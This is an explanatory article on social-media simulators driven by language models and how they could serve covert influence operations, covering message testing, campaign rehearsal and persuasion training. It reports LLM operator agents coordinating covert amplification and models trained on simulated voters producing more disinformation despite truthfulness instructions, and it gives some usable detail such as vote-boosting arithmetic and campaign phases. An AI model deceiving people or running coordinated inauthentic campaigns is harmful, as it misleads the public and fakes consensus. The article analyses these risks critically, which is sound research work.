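# Language-model social simulators: their possible use in influence operations, and what sandboxing can prevent

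## What a language-model social simulator is

A language-model social simulator is software in which many artificial users, called agents, post, react and change their opinions on an artificial social media platform. A large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) determines some or all of what they do. Each agent has a memory, a fixed list of actions it can take, and a persona, which is a description or posting history of the user the model is meant to imitate.

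Researchers build simulators to study how rumours spread or how changing a social media feed would affect a debate. Companies sell similar software as synthetic audiences for testing messages. A propagandist could use the same software to rehearse a covert campaign. Developers often respond to this concern by saying that their simulations run in isolation from any real platform. How much that isolation protects against misuse depends on what the programs compute and what users can take away from a run.

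### One time step

OASIS (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source program that can imitate either X or Reddit. It is a good example because later projects have extended it. Before a run, the software registers every user with a name, a self-description and some past posts, which come from real accounts or from a generator. Simulated time then advances in three-minute steps.

At each step, a scheduler randomly selects which agents are online, using the probability each agent has been assigned for that hour of the day. Suppose it selects a nurse who mostly posts about football. The recommender, which simulates a platform's feed algorithm, then chooses some posts to show her. In the X version, some come from accounts she follows, with the most-liked posts first. The rest come from strangers whose posts resemble her profile and recent activity, with a boost for newer posts and for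 authors with large followings. The program puts these posts into a prompt with her persona and a list of permitted actions, and sends it to the language model. The model returns a short structured answer containing some reasoning and a command, such as "repost" with the number of a post.

Yang and colleagues allowed 21 actions, including posting, commenting, following, muting and searching. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) reports that there were 23 by July 2025. One of the actions is to do nothing. The prompt steers the model towards it by saying "most of the time, you just don't feel like reposting", so how active the simulated platform is depends partly on that instruction.

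The software then carries out the command by updating a database. A new post adds a row to one table, and a follow changes another. At the next step, the recommender reads the updated database and may show the nurse's repost to other agents, which changes their prompts. When Yang and colleagues switched the recommender off, most posts stopped spreading early, after a single large account had broadcast them to its followers. Some entertainment topics kept spreading because many of their fans already followed one another.

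### Opinions as numbers

Social scientists simulated crowds long before language models existed. In an agent-based model, each agent follows a simple rule, and the researcher watches what happens when thousands of agents follow it at once. Models of opinion usually reduce an agent's view of a topic to one number, for example between 0 (wholly against) and 1 (wholly in favour).

Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, let two random agents meet and move closer together, on condition that they roughly agree already. Agents further apart than that "do not even bother to discuss". Modellers call this bounded confidence. In the notation of a follow-up by Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, two agents with opinions x and x′ adjust only if |x − x′| < d, and then:

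x becomes x + μ(x′ − x)

x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′)

Two agents influence each other only if the gap between their opinions is no larger than the threshold d. The parameter μ, between 0 and 0.5, sets how far each moves toward the other; at 0.5 they meet at the midpoint.

With a threshold of d = 0.25 and a step size of μ = 0.3, an agent at 0.40 and one at 0.60 are close enough to influence each other. The gap is 0.20, so each moves 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 toward the other, to 0.46 and 0.54. If the second agent next meets one at 0.90, the gap is 0.36 and neither moves. After many thousands of such meetings, the population settles into clusters that no longer influence each other. Weisbuch and colleagues found that the number of clusters is roughly the whole-number part of 1/(2d), which is two here. When d is above about 0.3, everyone ends up in one cluster. They also tried a mixed population of 192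 narrow-minded agents (d = 0.2) and 8 open-minded ones (d = 0.4). Two clusters formed at first, and then the open-minded agents slowly drew them together into one.

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, worked out when related models lead to consensus, polarization or fragmentation. A recent survey, *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), still includes the pairwise rule. Models like these take almost no computing power to run, and a reader can trace any result back to d and μ. But they don't represent text, so a clever slogan and a clumsy one enter the equations as the same number. A language-model agent takes the slogan's wording as input, which is most of the newer tools' appeal for anyone interested in persuasion.

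Using a language model takes more computing time and makes the simulation somewhat less transparent, since nobody can point to the parameter that made the nurse repost. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 300 agents took 26 minutes to run 30 steps on one high-end graphics processor. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between available computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent.

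### Hybrid simulators

One way to reduce the cost is to give a language model only to the most influential users. Mou, Wei and Huang (2024), in *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, built a simulator called HiSim this way because they observed that a small share of accounts writes most of what people read. They recreated episodes from three movements on Twitter, each with 1,000 users: #MeToo, Black Lives Matter and the overturning of Roe v. Wade. They selected the 100 accounts with the most retweets and 200 active accounts from those accounts' networks, and gave these 300 a language model, with a profile, a memory and five possible actions. Each of the other 700 had an attitude score between −1 and 1 and updated it by a numerical rule of the older kind.

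When a core user in HiSim writes a post, a second language model labels which side it takes, a sentiment tool scores how strongly, and the resulting number goes into the equations for the ordinary users. Mou and colleagues judged the influence of ordinary users on core users to be subtle and left it out, so the crowd can never change the opinion leaders' views. That may be a fair simplification for a week of hashtag activism, but it would be a poor one for studying how a crowd of fake ordinary users wears down a journalist.

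The savings vary by dataset. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) compares language-model time for each piece of information simulated. On one dataset, a simulator that runs the whole population on a language model needed 353 seconds, an adapted HiSim needed 53, and the paper's own hybrid, TriSim, needed about 20. On a second dataset, the times were 2,613, 177 and 560 seconds, so TriSim was slower than HiSim. *GASim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sped up the hybrid design itself by a factor of almost ten.

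### From a planned subreddit to a million accounts

This line of research begins with *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022), a design tool meant to show people planning an online community what it might look like once many people had joined. The designer of a subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit) typed in its purpose, its rules and about ten sample members. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, used these to generate a thousand personas and write their posts and replies, including those of trolls. The designer could then add a rule and see whether the trolling subsided. The team called the model's ability to imitate trolls "a feature, not a bug", since a forum's rules need testing against bad behaviour.

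To check plausibility, they regenerated 50 real subreddits that had opened after GPT-3's release and asked people to tell real conversations from generated ones. The judges got 41 per cent of the pairs wrong, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Sixteen designers also tried the tool on communities of their own. The problems they said they had not foreseen included Russian trolls shifting the tone of a forum on international affairs, so simulations included influence operations from the start, as a threat to defend against.

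A year later, much the same group published *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which put 25 agents into a small game town called Smallville and, unlike those earlier users, gave them simulated lives that continued over time. Each agent kept a diary in plain language. Before each decision, the software retrieved the entries that scored highest on relevance, recency and importance. From time to time, the model also condensed entries into broader conclusions and drew up plans. The researchers told one agent that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the invitation spread, and several agents turned up at the right time. Most later simulators use some form of this combination of memory, reflection and planning.

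OASIS extended simulation from a village to a social media platform. Its largest run had a million ordinary agents and 196 core accounts with big followings, and it took up to a week on 24 graphics processors. The million overstates how many agents took part, because each ordinary agent had only a 1 per cent chance of going online at each of 60 steps. That averages 0.6 appearances per agent, and more than half would never have acted. In that run the same accounts posted four true news items and four invented variants, and the invented ones drew more related posts on every topic. But "related" meant overlapping vocabulary, so the result concerns discussion more than belief, and four pairs are a very small sample.

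The results of the smaller OASIS experiments can be checked against real data. Yang and colleagues replayed 198 real Twitter cascades, each with 100 to 700 users. The simulated curves for how many people joined in, and how far and how widely the post travelled, differed from the real ones by about 30 per cent on average, and the simulated chains of reposts were too short. The team also repeated an earlier experiment on people in its simulated Reddit, where some comments started with a single dislike. People had tended to correct for the unfair start, but the agents added more dislikes. In a long discussion about whether a novelist should take a career risk, agents that began with cautious views became steadily more cautious, and the shift was larger when the researchers used an uncensored model, one with its safety training removed.

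Later simulators include AgentSociety, which runs more than 10,000 agents with jobs, daily travel and social ties, and SocioVerse, which draws its population from the profiles of 10 million real users. A critical review by Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, covers both. *SocioVerse2*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), added the ability to stop a run, copy it, change one copy and compare how the two unfold. Other teams work mainly on efficiency, as in *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* (2026), which exploits the shape of the follower network.

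### What the tools are for

Simulators have a legitimate use because it is hard to experiment on real platforms. A company that wants to know what a new ranking rule does over six months must test it on users who never agreed to take part, and other changes to the product make the result harder to interpret. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, add that changes to ranking, promotion or moderation can treat people unfairly at scale. Their simulator extends OASIS to services like TikTok and lets the experimenter replace one policy, such as the promotion rule, while keeping the rest of the simulated world fixed. The language model is optional, and calibrated formulas generate much of the viewing behaviour.

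Outside researchers also have trouble getting access to platforms. In *SimSpark*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) note that X charged about $100 a month for up to 10,000 posts, and that scholars running experiments on a live platform cannot ensure that participants are informed and have consented. A simulated platform avoids both problems, but it is useful only if its results are meaningful. Taillandier and colleagues accept language-model agents for games and training, and for generating hypotheses if the patterns persist under a reworded prompt and with a different model. They think that explaining causes requires hybrid simulations with inspectable rules, and that precise predictions, such as election forecasts, currently have no methodological support.

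### Dual use and related terms

Simulators are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. One question Lin and colleagues hope to answer is which promotional content will catch consumers' attention, and the same software could be used to test an advertisement for a soft drink or a lie about a ballot. Yang and colleagues warn that OASIS could help people manipulate online discourse or run misinformation campaigns. They also suggest, as a promising direction for research, training language models to be more influential, with other agents' reactions as the reward.

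An influence operation is an organised and usually covert campaign to shift what a population believes or does. Many rely on coordinated amplification, in which several accounts act together to make content look more popular, or more widely believed, than it is. A handful of accounts can be enough under Reddit's published ranking formula, which OASIS copies. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the score is the base-10 logarithm of the difference, plus the posting time in seconds divided by 45,000. Nine friendly accounts that upvote a post in its first minutes, taking its net vote from 1 to 10, therefore raise its score as much as going from 10 to 100 would, or as much as being posted twelve and a half hours later. OASIS as released gives agents no way to plan this together, so *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* had to add shared channels before its agents could collude.

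The word "sandbox" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. In computer security, it means an environment that stops its contents from acting on the outside world. Park and colleagues use it for Smallville, a game world in the style of The Sims, whose agents ran on ChatGPT through a connection to another company's service. Calling a simulation a sandbox therefore does not necessarily mean that it is isolated.

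Uplift is how much more successful a misuser is with a tool than without it. Propagandists already have polls, advertising dashboards and their own experience. If a simulator ranks ten slogans no better than an experienced campaigner would, it gives that campaigner almost no uplift, however realistic the simulated arguments look. A newcomer might gain a good deal from the same ranking.

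## How a simulator could serve an influence operation

Papers on social simulators often cover misuse in a single sentence. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that GASim could help someone generate or amplify harmful content. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) mentions "targeted persuasion or manipulation at scale", and *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) mentions synthetic narratives for propaganda. These are warnings about possible misuse, and they don't explain how a simulation of artificial users would affect real ones.

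A simulator could serve an influence operation in at least four ways. An operator could connect the simulated users to real accounts. They could test messages on the simulated users and send the most effective messages to real people. They could rehearse a whole campaign to find out which timing or targets work. Or they could train a language model to persuade by letting it practise on simulated targets. The first use takes working software out of the simulator, the second a piece of text, the third a plan and the fourth a trained model.

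### Connecting the agents to real accounts

If a simulator sent an agent's commands to a real platform instead of its own database, the agent would be a social media bot. Lin and colleagues warn that agents like those in SimSpark could spread propaganda and pass as genuine users if "indiscriminately deployed" on real platforms. They had used research on bot detection to learn what makes accounts look automated and to make their agents more lifelike. The agents' posts were still more formal and polite than most of what people write online.

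In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), Schwager, Münker and colleagues measured how well a model can imitate a particular person. They gave the model a post and some information about a real user, asked it to write that user's reply, and compared the result with what the user actually wrote. They call this conditioned comment prediction.

The researchers tested three small models that anyone can download, on English and German posts from X and on reader comments from RTL, Luxembourg's main news broadcaster. For each language, they fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 3,800 users and tested them on 650 others. They gave the models up to 29 of a user's earlier exchanges, a biography that a larger model had inferred from those exchanges, both, or neither. The real exchanges helped the models more than the biography did. Without fine-tuning, a model that had only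 the biography wrote replies almost five times too long.

One of the main scores is embedding distance, which measures how far apart two texts are in meaning, from 0 (the same) to 2. For the Llama 3.1 model in English, with both kinds of information, fine-tuning reduced the distance from 0.420 to 0.397. BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.053 to 0.083. In German, the embedding distance hardly fell. In Luxembourgish, it rose from 0.579 to 0.605, although the replies now had a realistic length.

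The fine-tuned model's replies varied a lot in how closely they matched what users had written. One user responded to a post about Skittles going "woke" by saying they had never really liked Skittles and now knew why. The model wrote "Now I know why I never liked them", at a distance of 0.08 from the user's reply. Another user answered a complaint about a pointless meeting with "Story of my life". The model wrote "You should be grateful you have a job", at a distance of 0.58.

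In their ethics statement, Schwager and colleagues name coordinated inauthentic behaviour (networks of fake accounts that act together) and micro-targeted disinformation as possible misuses. They are particularly concerned that fine-tuned models performed strongly with only 5 to 10 examples of a user's past replies, because an adversary could collect these from public pages.

Their scores support a narrower worry. A fine-tuned model given no information about the user already reached a distance of 0.418, and adding the user's history and biography improved that by only 0.021. The model mostly learned how people on X reply in general, and much less about how a particular person replies. That may be enough to fill a thread with plausible strangers, but it is weak evidence that the model could impersonate someone to their friends. The team also relied on automatic scores and did not ask people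 whether the replies fooled them.

### Why plausible strangers might be enough

An influence operation may not need to impersonate specific people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, argues that the larger danger is a fabricated consensus. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older bot networks tended to repeat the same text on a schedule, so detectors could look for suspicious similarity. A swarm would be harder to detect this way because its agents vary their text.

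People take their cues from what others seem to think, often more than from evidence. But a crowd can judge well only if its members judge independently. A swarm could plant one claim in many communities that otherwise disagree, and like its own posts, until the claim appeared to have support on all sides.

Suppose ten people judge a claim independently and post their opinions, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. Each opinion shifts the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If eight believe the claim and two reject it, a reader who began undecided should put the odds at 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1 in favour. But suppose the reader sees the same ten posts when one operator wrote all eight supporting ones, and would have done so whether or not the claim was true. Those eight posts are not evidence for the claim, and the two remaining opinions make the odds 9 to 4 against.

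It is less clear how much of this a swarm could achieve in practice. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a covert Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human labour, because people are expensive, slow and able to revise their approach only so often. AI would loosen those limits. It would do less to extend the campaign's reach, since making posts cheaper to write doesn't by itself put them in front of people who would not otherwise see them.

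They expect fabricated consensus to work best where platforms reward coordinated messages from unverified sources, and less well if people become more sceptical or move to smaller communities.

### Testing messages before people see them

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) described an early version of message testing. They compared language models to laboratory mice, which are imperfect models of human bodies but let researchers test drugs that would be slow, expensive or unethical to test on people. They also saw that someone could pair a simulated audience with a generator of candidate messages and refine those messages at computer speed. Only the message that performed best would then need to be used outside the simulation.

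Legitimate researchers follow much the same procedure. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar asked a model how a representative sample of Americans would respond to different experimental materials, then compared the simulated answers. The team also assessed using the method to select interventions, and the risk that it could be misused.

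Some simulators also give reasons for their agents' behavior. SimSpark displays why an agent acted or did nothing, and one of the professionals who tried it told Lin and colleagues that marketers could learn from "the reasons why agents refuse to like or follow us". A propagandist could likewise learn from the objections of unconvinced agents. But the model generates these explanations too, and real people may have other reasons for scrolling past.

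Micro-targeting goes further by choosing a different message for each kind of person. Schwager and colleagues warn that an operator could turn their profiling method to this use, inferring someone's outlook from past replies and then writing something designed to appeal to it. Micro-targeting requires a simulation that gets the differences between people right, which is harder than getting the average right. When Griffin and colleagues simulated an experiment on populist news framing, the model reproduced several of the overall effects but missed how the effect of the framing depended on how deprived people felt relative to others.

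*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* argues that weak predictions could still be dangerous in bulk, because the agents need no special training and an operator could run thousands of them. Its agents predicted Serbian participants' reactions to posts with a score of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining many such predictions would help if the agents made independent mistakes, which would cancel out in an average. But agents that run on the same model probably share many of their mistakes, and the paper documents a bias towards positive reactions. A uniform bias would leave a ranking of posts intact, but a shared misunderstanding of one topic would distort it, however many agents the operator added.

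Simulated opinions can also cause harm when they are wrong, because they can themselves be used as propaganda, which only needs to look credible. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) tests whether simulated users change sides when the context of a Reddit discussion is rewritten, and notes that others could adapt the method to "fabricate synthetic public opinion at scale". Zhang and colleagues, who built SocioVerse2, worry that someone could present simulation results as "evidence" for discriminatory policies.

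### Rehearsing a campaign

Unlike a message test, which treats each reader separately, a rehearsal follows how people react to one another over several days, and lets the operator change the plan and run it again. *IntervenSim* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for questions of this kind. Some of its agents represent governments, media organisations or opinion leaders. At each step they can publicise an event, restrict its visibility, rebut misinformation, respond to the public, make a formal announcement or do nothing. Other agents represent whole groups of the public, and their reactions influence what the institutions do next.

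The *IntervenSim* team replayed real news events with some of the interventions removed or moved. In a case about spoiled pork in a school cafeteria, a second wave of attention disappeared when the team left out an announcement. In a case about raising the retirement age, restricting the topic earlier, on the second day, reduced engagement throughout the simulated period. The team acknowledges that people could misuse the framework to explore "strategies for amplifying, suppressing, or reframing public attention". A censor would need only the finding that acting early is more effective.

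That finding is hard to verify. The researchers could compare the ordinary runs with the real view counts for each event, but they had no real counts for the altered runs, because the authorities had not actually acted sooner. *IntervenSim* also leaves out recommendation, ranking and moderation, which a covert campaign on a real platform would have to deal with.

Other simulators are at least as well suited to rehearsing an influence operation. SocioVerse2 can compare altered copies of the same run, and its developers list optimising misinformation campaigns as a possible misuse. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates whole influence campaigns so that researchers can vary them and compare the results.

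*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) describes two simulated populations that could inform other plans, both helpful and harmful. Emergency planners could simulate the crowd at a large event to find weak points in an evacuation procedure, but an attacker could use the same simulation to cause as much harm as possible. A government could simulate immigrant populations to see how support policies affect jobs, housing or access to healthcare. Nativist leaders could use that simulation to learn how immigrants respond to enforcement operations and find the most exclusionary deportation strategy, or cite its forecasts to justify harsher border controls.

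Both cases are hypothetical, and neither is an influence operation in the usual sense. They show that it can be hard to tell a simulation's purpose from its code. Luo and colleagues say the difference lies in the balance of power between the institution that runs the simulation and the people it represents, and they argue for conditions on using simulations in policy.

Accuracy is also a concern, since an untested simulation can mislead well-meaning officials. Only some kinds of misuse require accuracy. An attacker who wants a working plan needs the crowd simulation to be roughly right, but a politician who wants a pretext for closing a border can use a badly wrong forecast.

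### Training a model to persuade

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a simple version of what Yang and colleagues had proposed for OASIS. El and Zou used simulated reactions to train models that write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. In the election task, a small language model read a real candidate's biography and wrote two campaign statements. Twenty simulated voters, each with a different persona, read both, wrote their thoughts and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the statement most voters preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the voters' thoughts.

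Simulated voters preferred the Llama model trained with text feedback to its untrained version in about 54.9 per cent of contests. An automated checker flagged 6.4 per cent of the trained model's statements as disinformation, up from 5.1 per cent before training. The paper's abstract pairs this gain in votes with an increase in disinformation from a different model, trained by the simpler method. The increase in disinformation was common but not universal. On social media posts, text feedback raised the Qwen model's disinformation rate from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent but lowered Llama's from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

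El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, but the models still produced falsehoods. An operator who only wanted votes might therefore get falsehoods without asking for them. The trained model is a file that works without the simulated voters, and the operator can copy it to any suitable computer.

A model could also learn tricks that work only on the simulated audience it trained with. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small Llama model to persuade a larger one, then tested it on models from two other developers. It had become more persuasive to those as well, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of a single target. Frontier models were still more persuasive than the trained model, so an operator with access to one might gain more by using it directly than by training a small model.

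Simulated targets make such training cheap because people no longer have to supply and label all the conversations. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) notes that these targets can be biased, drift out of character and react to small changes in the prompt. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) identifies realistic simulation as one of two central challenges in this kind of training. Real people resist persuasion for different reasons, such as a settled belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of being pushed or ambivalence, and each calls for a different approach. If simulated targets all resist in the same way, the model can't learn these different approaches.

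### Which uses need a simulator

An operator running agents on real accounts needs very little of what a simulator provides. The real platform already has a feed and a population. The operator still needs a language model, a way to store memories, and accounts, but no simulator supplies the accounts. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) looks at small models that operators can run themselves, since an outside provider might discover the operation or cut it off. It concludes that fully automated production of influence content is already within reach.

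*On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes a wargame in which participants ran bots on a simulated platform. Those who knew the programming language Python reported that social media and AI interfaces were surprisingly easy to master. The researchers take this as a sign that the practical barrier to similar operations elsewhere is low. The wargame may have given participants useful practice, but those tools are available without it.

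The swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe don't depend on simulated people either. They would learn from real users, perhaps through millions of small live experiments. The paper does cite the Smallville agents among the advances behind swarms, so swarms and social simulators both draw on that work. But it discusses simulation as a way for defenders to test detectors.

Testing messages in a simulation requires a stand-in for the audience, but a prompt that describes a voter may be enough, without a simulated network or feed. The main advantages over live testing are speed and secrecy. Failed drafts never appear in public, where they might expose the operator's accounts. Live tests, however, measure real reactions. An operator with thousands of working accounts might use a simulation only to discard the worst drafts, while someone with no accounts and no money for polling would have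 more to gain.

Training a persuasive model takes many judgments. El and Zou's election task had 1,024 candidates and 20 voters, so one round of training required 20,480 judgments. An operator could pay people to make them or use engagement data from a real platform, but simulated voters are faster and more private. El and Zou's voters never talked to one another, so this method doesn't need a simulated platform either.

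Rehearsal is the only use that needs the whole simulator, because its results depend on who sees which post and how people respond to each other. It is also the most demanding use, because an error on the first day changes what everyone sees on the second, and the operator cannot check alternative plans against reality without carrying them out. The operator could instead rely on experience from earlier campaigns, which covers fewer possibilities but comes from real audiences.

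## Influence campaigns run inside simulated platforms

Rehearsing a campaign needs a whole simulated platform more than any other use does, and several research teams have tried it. They put covert operators and ordinary users on the same artificial platform, give the operators a goal, and record what changes. *IO Factory*, from August 2026, is the most complete attempt, and its team includes several people who warned about AI swarms in *Science*. It uses OASIS as the platform and adds a campaign and a system for measuring the campaign's effects.

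### Civilians, operators and a manager

The simulator has three types of actor. Civilians are ordinary simulated users, each with a persona and a place in the follower network, and the software measures only their opinions. Operators have accounts that look like anyone else's, but they receive private instructions. The manager has no account. It reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends guidance to the operators, so it can influence civilians only through them.

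A campaign goes through ten phases. During reconnaissance, operators study the population without posting. In narrative design, the language model drafts messages for each opinion the campaign wants to shift, with keywords and emotional hooks. Operators build up a presence on the platform in the infrastructure phase and publish the first campaign posts in the content production phase. During laundering, they relay and cross-reference material already on the platform. They join civilians' conversations during integration and push for wide circulation during amplification. During absorption, they step back while civilians continue to see material already in circulation. In the adaptation phase, the manager reviews progress and can send the campaign back to an earlier phase, and the run ends with an evaluation phase.

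The developers took this sequence from frameworks that analysts use to describe real operations, so a run that follows it doesn't show that a language model would plan a campaign this way on its own.

### From a post to a changed opinion

In *IO Factory*, a post has no effect just because an operator wrote it. It must first appear in a civilian's feed, search results or recommendations. If the civilian encounters it there, the software can record an exposure. A language model acting as a judge then rates the post: whether it is relevant to the opinion in question, which side it takes, how persuasive it is, and how confident the judge is in its reading. Finally, a fixed formula turns these ratings into a change in the civilian's opinion, which is a number from 0 to 10:

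Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

The symbols have these meanings:

- Δ is the change in the civilian's opinion from this exposure.
- p is how persuasive the judge considers the post.
- τ (tau) is how much this civilian trusts the source.
- u is a weight for the individual civilian, which makes some people easier to move than others.
- r is a weight for repetition, which shrinks as the same civilian sees the same item again.
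- λ (lambda) is the update rate, a general setting for how easily this particular opinion moves.
- d is the direction in which the post pushes, up or down.
- γ (gamma) is the judge's confidence.

The software adds Δ to the old opinion and limits the result to between 0 and 10. The repetition weight is r = max(ρ_min, ρⁿ), where n is the number of times the civilian has already seen the item, ρ (rho) is a decay factor and ρ_min is a floor.

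Suppose a civilian whose trust in public institutions is 5 sees a post calling them corrupt. The judge gives the post a persuasiveness of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.8. The civilian's trust in the source is 0.5, the user weight is 1 and the update rate is 0.5. On the first exposure r is 1, so the change is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.12, and trust falls to 4.88. With a decay factor of 0.5 and a low enough floor, the second exposure lowers trust by 0.06 and the third by 0.03. Without a floor, repeated exposure to the same post could lower this civilian's trust by no more than 0.24 in total, so an operator would do better to write a new post than to keep repeating the old one.

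### How large the effects were

Opinions in a simulation can drift without any campaign, so *IO Factory* pairs each campaign run with a baseline run. The baseline has the same civilians, platform and formula, but no operators and no manager. The measure of success is called directional lift:

L = q × [(average change with the campaign) − (average change without it)]

Here q is 1 if the campaign aims to raise the opinion and −1 if it aims to lower it. If a campaign aims to lower trust, and trust falls by 0.5 with the campaign and 0.2 without it, the difference is −0.3 and the lift is 0.3. A positive lift always means that the campaign moved opinion in the intended direction.

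The team ran 13 matched pairs for each of two designs. Every run had 10,000 civilians, and the campaign runs added 1,000 operators. In the first design, one campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. The lifts were 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.132 for eating insects. In the second, the campaign tried to reduce trust in public institutions, and the lift was 0.336. All three lifts were statistically significant, though the largest was only about 3 per cent of the scale.

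Besides the difference in lift, about 90 per cent of the exposures that the software processed in the institutions campaign changed a civilian's score, compared with about 30 per cent for the other two opinions. By the end, institutions appeared in 43 per cent of civilians' measured posts, while Russia and insects together appeared in 4 per cent. The software records every step, so the team can also see when opinions moved. Opinions on Russia and insects moved mostly when operators published their first posts, while opinions on institutions moved mostly during amplification.

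The size of these effects depends on a rule that the developers chose. The formula multiplies its factors together, so halving λ halves every change in opinion, whatever the posts say. The developers also decided how the effect of repetition decays and how much source trust matters. The rule largely determines the direction of the result too. As long as the weights aren't negative, a message can fail to persuade a civilian but can't push their opinion the opposite way, so a backlash could come only from posts by other users. The reported runs used only one language model, Gemma 4, so the same model wrote the propaganda and rated its persuasiveness.

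The paper discloses most of this, describing its figures as simulator results that "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness". A larger run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, tested only whether the software could handle that many agents.

### Leaving the effect to the language model

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents the opinions of real Reddit users on one of four topics, added 80 agents that always argued against the initial majority, and ran 50 rounds of discussion. A language model labelled every post as for, against or unclear, and the researchers counted the labels. The simulation used no formula to update opinions. An agent changed its mind when the model, having read the discussion, wrote something different.

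The results varied widely by topic. Compared with a run without the 80 agents, opposition to capitalism rose from 2.0 to 35.2 per cent of the simulated users. The opposing side grew from 7.5 to 20.0 per cent on abortion and from zero to 0.5 per cent on feminism, although some supporters of feminism moved to an unclear position. He and colleagues attribute the differences to the existing consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. That explanation fits their own figures poorly, because without the added agents 89.4 per cent of users ended up in favour of capitalism and only 79.5 per cent in favour of feminism. The pattern could equally reflect how readily the language model abandons each position.

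They also varied the number of added agents, using the abortion topic. Adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, 40 had some effect, and 80 and 160 had more. A separate test suggests that this reflects visibility rather than a critical mass. In a population of 50, a single added agent whose posts everyone could see raised the opposing side's share from 10.4 to 42.9 per cent, a larger effect than 20 agents had when they competed for attention.

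When the 80 agents left after round 10, the opposing side finished about 1 percentage point above the baseline. When they left after round 30, it finished 5.5 points above. He and colleagues conclude that an operation could shift opinion, withdraw, and leave nothing for investigators to find. However, the simulated users read only that discussion in the remaining rounds, while real people would have had other things to read and do.

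### Operators who know their teammates

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) examines how attackers organise themselves, using a simulation of 50 agents on a platform resembling X. Ten were operators, who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 had profiles derived from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election. Half of these leaned towards the campaign's message and half against it.

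The researchers varied how much the operators knew about one another. In the first setting, they shared a goal but didn't know who else was working towards it. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they met in a private channel every five steps, looked at how their posts had performed, and each made three recommendations. Another agent, the orchestrator, combined these into a ranked list of five strategies for the operators to follow. Each setting ran three times, for 50 steps.

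| Measure | Shared goal only | Teammates known | Group deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering among operators (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Operators' reshares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what pairs of operators reshared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reshares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

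Clustering measures how often two accounts that both interact with a third also interact with each other. Operators who only knew who their teammates were scored almost as high on this measure as those who held meetings. They followed one another, reshared one another's posts and copied what had already worked. One operator's stated reason for resharing a post was that several teammates had already engaged with it. Orlando and colleagues conclude that a platform feature that shows like-minded accounts who their allies are could produce much of the coordination people usually attribute to central command.

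The evidence for this finding is stronger for the shape of the network than for the spread of the message. Knowing teammates produced less than half of the total gain in the hashtag's share of posts and in the overlap of reshares. The hashtag figure also includes the operators' own posts, and it varied widely across only three runs per setting. The network result is limited too, because ten operators can have at most 90 one-way links among themselves. They already had about 80 in the second setting, so deliberation could add few more.

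Orlando and colleagues emphasise that the operators had no coordination guidelines, but their appendix describes the prompt for the second setting as adding "explicit instructions for coordination" as well as the names. Those instructions may account for some of the jump.

In the third setting, the operators settled on strategies that resemble those of real campaigns, such as boosting posts that were already doing well, keeping to shared phrases and replying to receptive outsiders. The language model's training data probably included descriptions of such tactics, so this isn't much evidence that the agents worked them out from experience.

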